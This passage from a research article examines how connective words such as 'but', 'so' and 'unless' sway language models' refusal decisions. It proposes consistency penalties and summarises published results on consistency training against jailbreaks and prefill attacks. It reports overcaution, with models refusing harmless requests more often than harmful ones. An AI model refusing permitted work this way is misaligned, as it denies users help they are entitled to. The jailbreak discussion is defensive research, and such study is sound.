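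Some methods improved discrimination between harmful and harmless requests, but not reliably. RAPO raised d′ from 0.43 to 0.78 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.26 to 0.93 in Olmo. In Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B it lowered d′ below zero, which means the models refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own traces, was the only method that raised d′ in all three models in the table, but only by 0.07 to 0.20.

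The inserted text also reduced the trace's influence on refusals. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the number of stance changes that significantly affected the refusal rate fell from 0.14 per trace to between 0.01 and 0.05. In Olmo, it fell by more than 60% with all three methods. One exception was SafeRemind in GPT-OSS-20B, where it rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

It would be fine for fewer changes to affect the outcome if the model's initial decision were correct. Here, a warning to be careful more likely settles the outcome early, even for harmless requests. Refusals can depend on that warning too.

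Ri and colleagues still see some hope in the rare changes of stance that do matter, which training might reward, but they leave the method open. One version would reward a change by how far it moves the refusal rate in the correct direction, so that a fall from 80% to 30% on a harmless request earns 0.5. An obvious risk is that the model learns to start with needless suspicion and earn the reward by dropping it, so the reward would also have to depend on the final outcome.

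### A penalty on pairs of requests

Training could also target connectives directly. Let x be a request, x′ the same request with a near-synonym for one connective, and p and q the model's probabilities of refusing them. A suitable penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

D(p, q) = ½[p log(p/m) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − m))] + ½[q log(q/m) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − m))], where m = (p + q)/2.

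If the model refuses 10% of the time with "but" and 40% with "yet", D is 0.063. If the rates are 10% and 14%, it is only 0.002. D is zero when the rates are equal, even if the model refuses both requests every time, so the penalty needs a partner. The full loss would be

L = (ordinary loss for refusing or answering correctly) + λD(p, q),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The ordinary loss would also cover a third version of the request, in which a different connective changes what the user is asking. For the cleaners, it would teach the model to refuse with "because" and "since" and to answer with "unless". The penalty would apply only to the first two.

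A refusal is a whole reply, so the model doesn't output a single probability of refusing. The experimenter could estimate that probability by sampling replies and counting refusals, but training on the estimate would require reinforcement learning. Predicting refusals with a classifier on the activations at the end of the prompt would take less compute, but training might then change those activations without changing the replies.

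Nobody has tested this penalty on connectives. The closest tested method is consistency training, which teaches a model to treat a prompt with an irrelevant addition like the same prompt without it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used harmful requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered inside a jailbreak. They trained the model to respond to the jailbreak version with its refusal of the plain one. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate on one set of attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

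The training also caused over-refusal. This model let through 5.7% of attacks and answered 75.5% of harmless requests, each averaged over two tests. A version trained to match activations instead of replies let through 38.1% and answered 88.3%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would reduce over-refusal. They also warn that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe if its original behaviour was wrong, so they kept only requests that the model had refused in plain form.

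*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses similar pairs, with 100 harmful requests and their jailbreak versions. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies the Jensen–Shannon divergence to attention weights and extends the approach to prefill attacks. But a jailbreak adds a whole passage that the model should always ignore, whereas the model should ignore a change of connective only in some cases.

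Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, show two ways such training could go wrong. They trained two models with four kinds of consistency training to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B" in multiple-choice questions. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The training examples always placed the hint before the question, and the training usually had a much weaker effect on hints placed elsewhere. In the clearest case, it removed 82% of the errors caused by wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% of those caused by comparable hints placed after them.

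A connective penalty could fail in the same ways. The model might learn to ignore "unless" as well as "since", or become robust only when the connective appears in the same position as in training. Gupta and colleagues made one method's training targets depend on whether the hint was right, and this mostly weakened the training. The ordinary loss and the penalty might therefore also work against each other.

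There is still some reason to think a model could learn to tell "because" from "unless". Gupta and colleagues compared right and wrong hints on questions the model couldn't answer unaided, so it had little basis for telling the hints apart. The difference between the two connectives, however, appears in the request itself. To check whether a model had learned it, an experimenter would need to test connectives, positions and topics absent from the training data and compare the results with the resampling baseline.

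### A preference at the turn

The penalty on pairs of requests deals with connectives that the user writes. An experimenter could address connectives in the model's own trace by adapting TTPO, the single-token preference loss that Park and Lei used on logic puzzles. Suppose a trace about a harmless request reaches "The user wants to clear a wasps' nest," and the model gives "so" and "but" equal probability as the next word. If the model answers the request in 90% of continuations from "so" and 60% from "but", then "so" is the preferred token. Using 100 continuations from each word would avoid much of the noise in Park and Lei's pairs.

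If training cut the probability of "but" from 50% to 20%, the model would answer 84% of the time instead of 75%, because it would choose the better word more often. But the 30-point gap in answer rate between the two words would remain, so whether the model refused would depend on that word as much as before.

The experimenter could close the gap by applying the divergence penalty to the refusal rates after "so" and "but", alongside the ordinary loss. The two words needn't be near-synonyms here, because the user's request is the same whichever one the model writes, and so is the correct outcome.

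This is also untested, and it carries a risk that the penalty on requests does not. A model could satisfy it by settling the outcome before the trace begins and ignoring what it writes afterwards. That would remove the effective changes of stance that Ri and colleagues hope to reward. The experimenter should check that new content in the trace still affects the outcome, for instance by adding that the user means to put the wasp poison in someone's food. The model should then refuse, whether the sentence before this addition began with "so" or "but".
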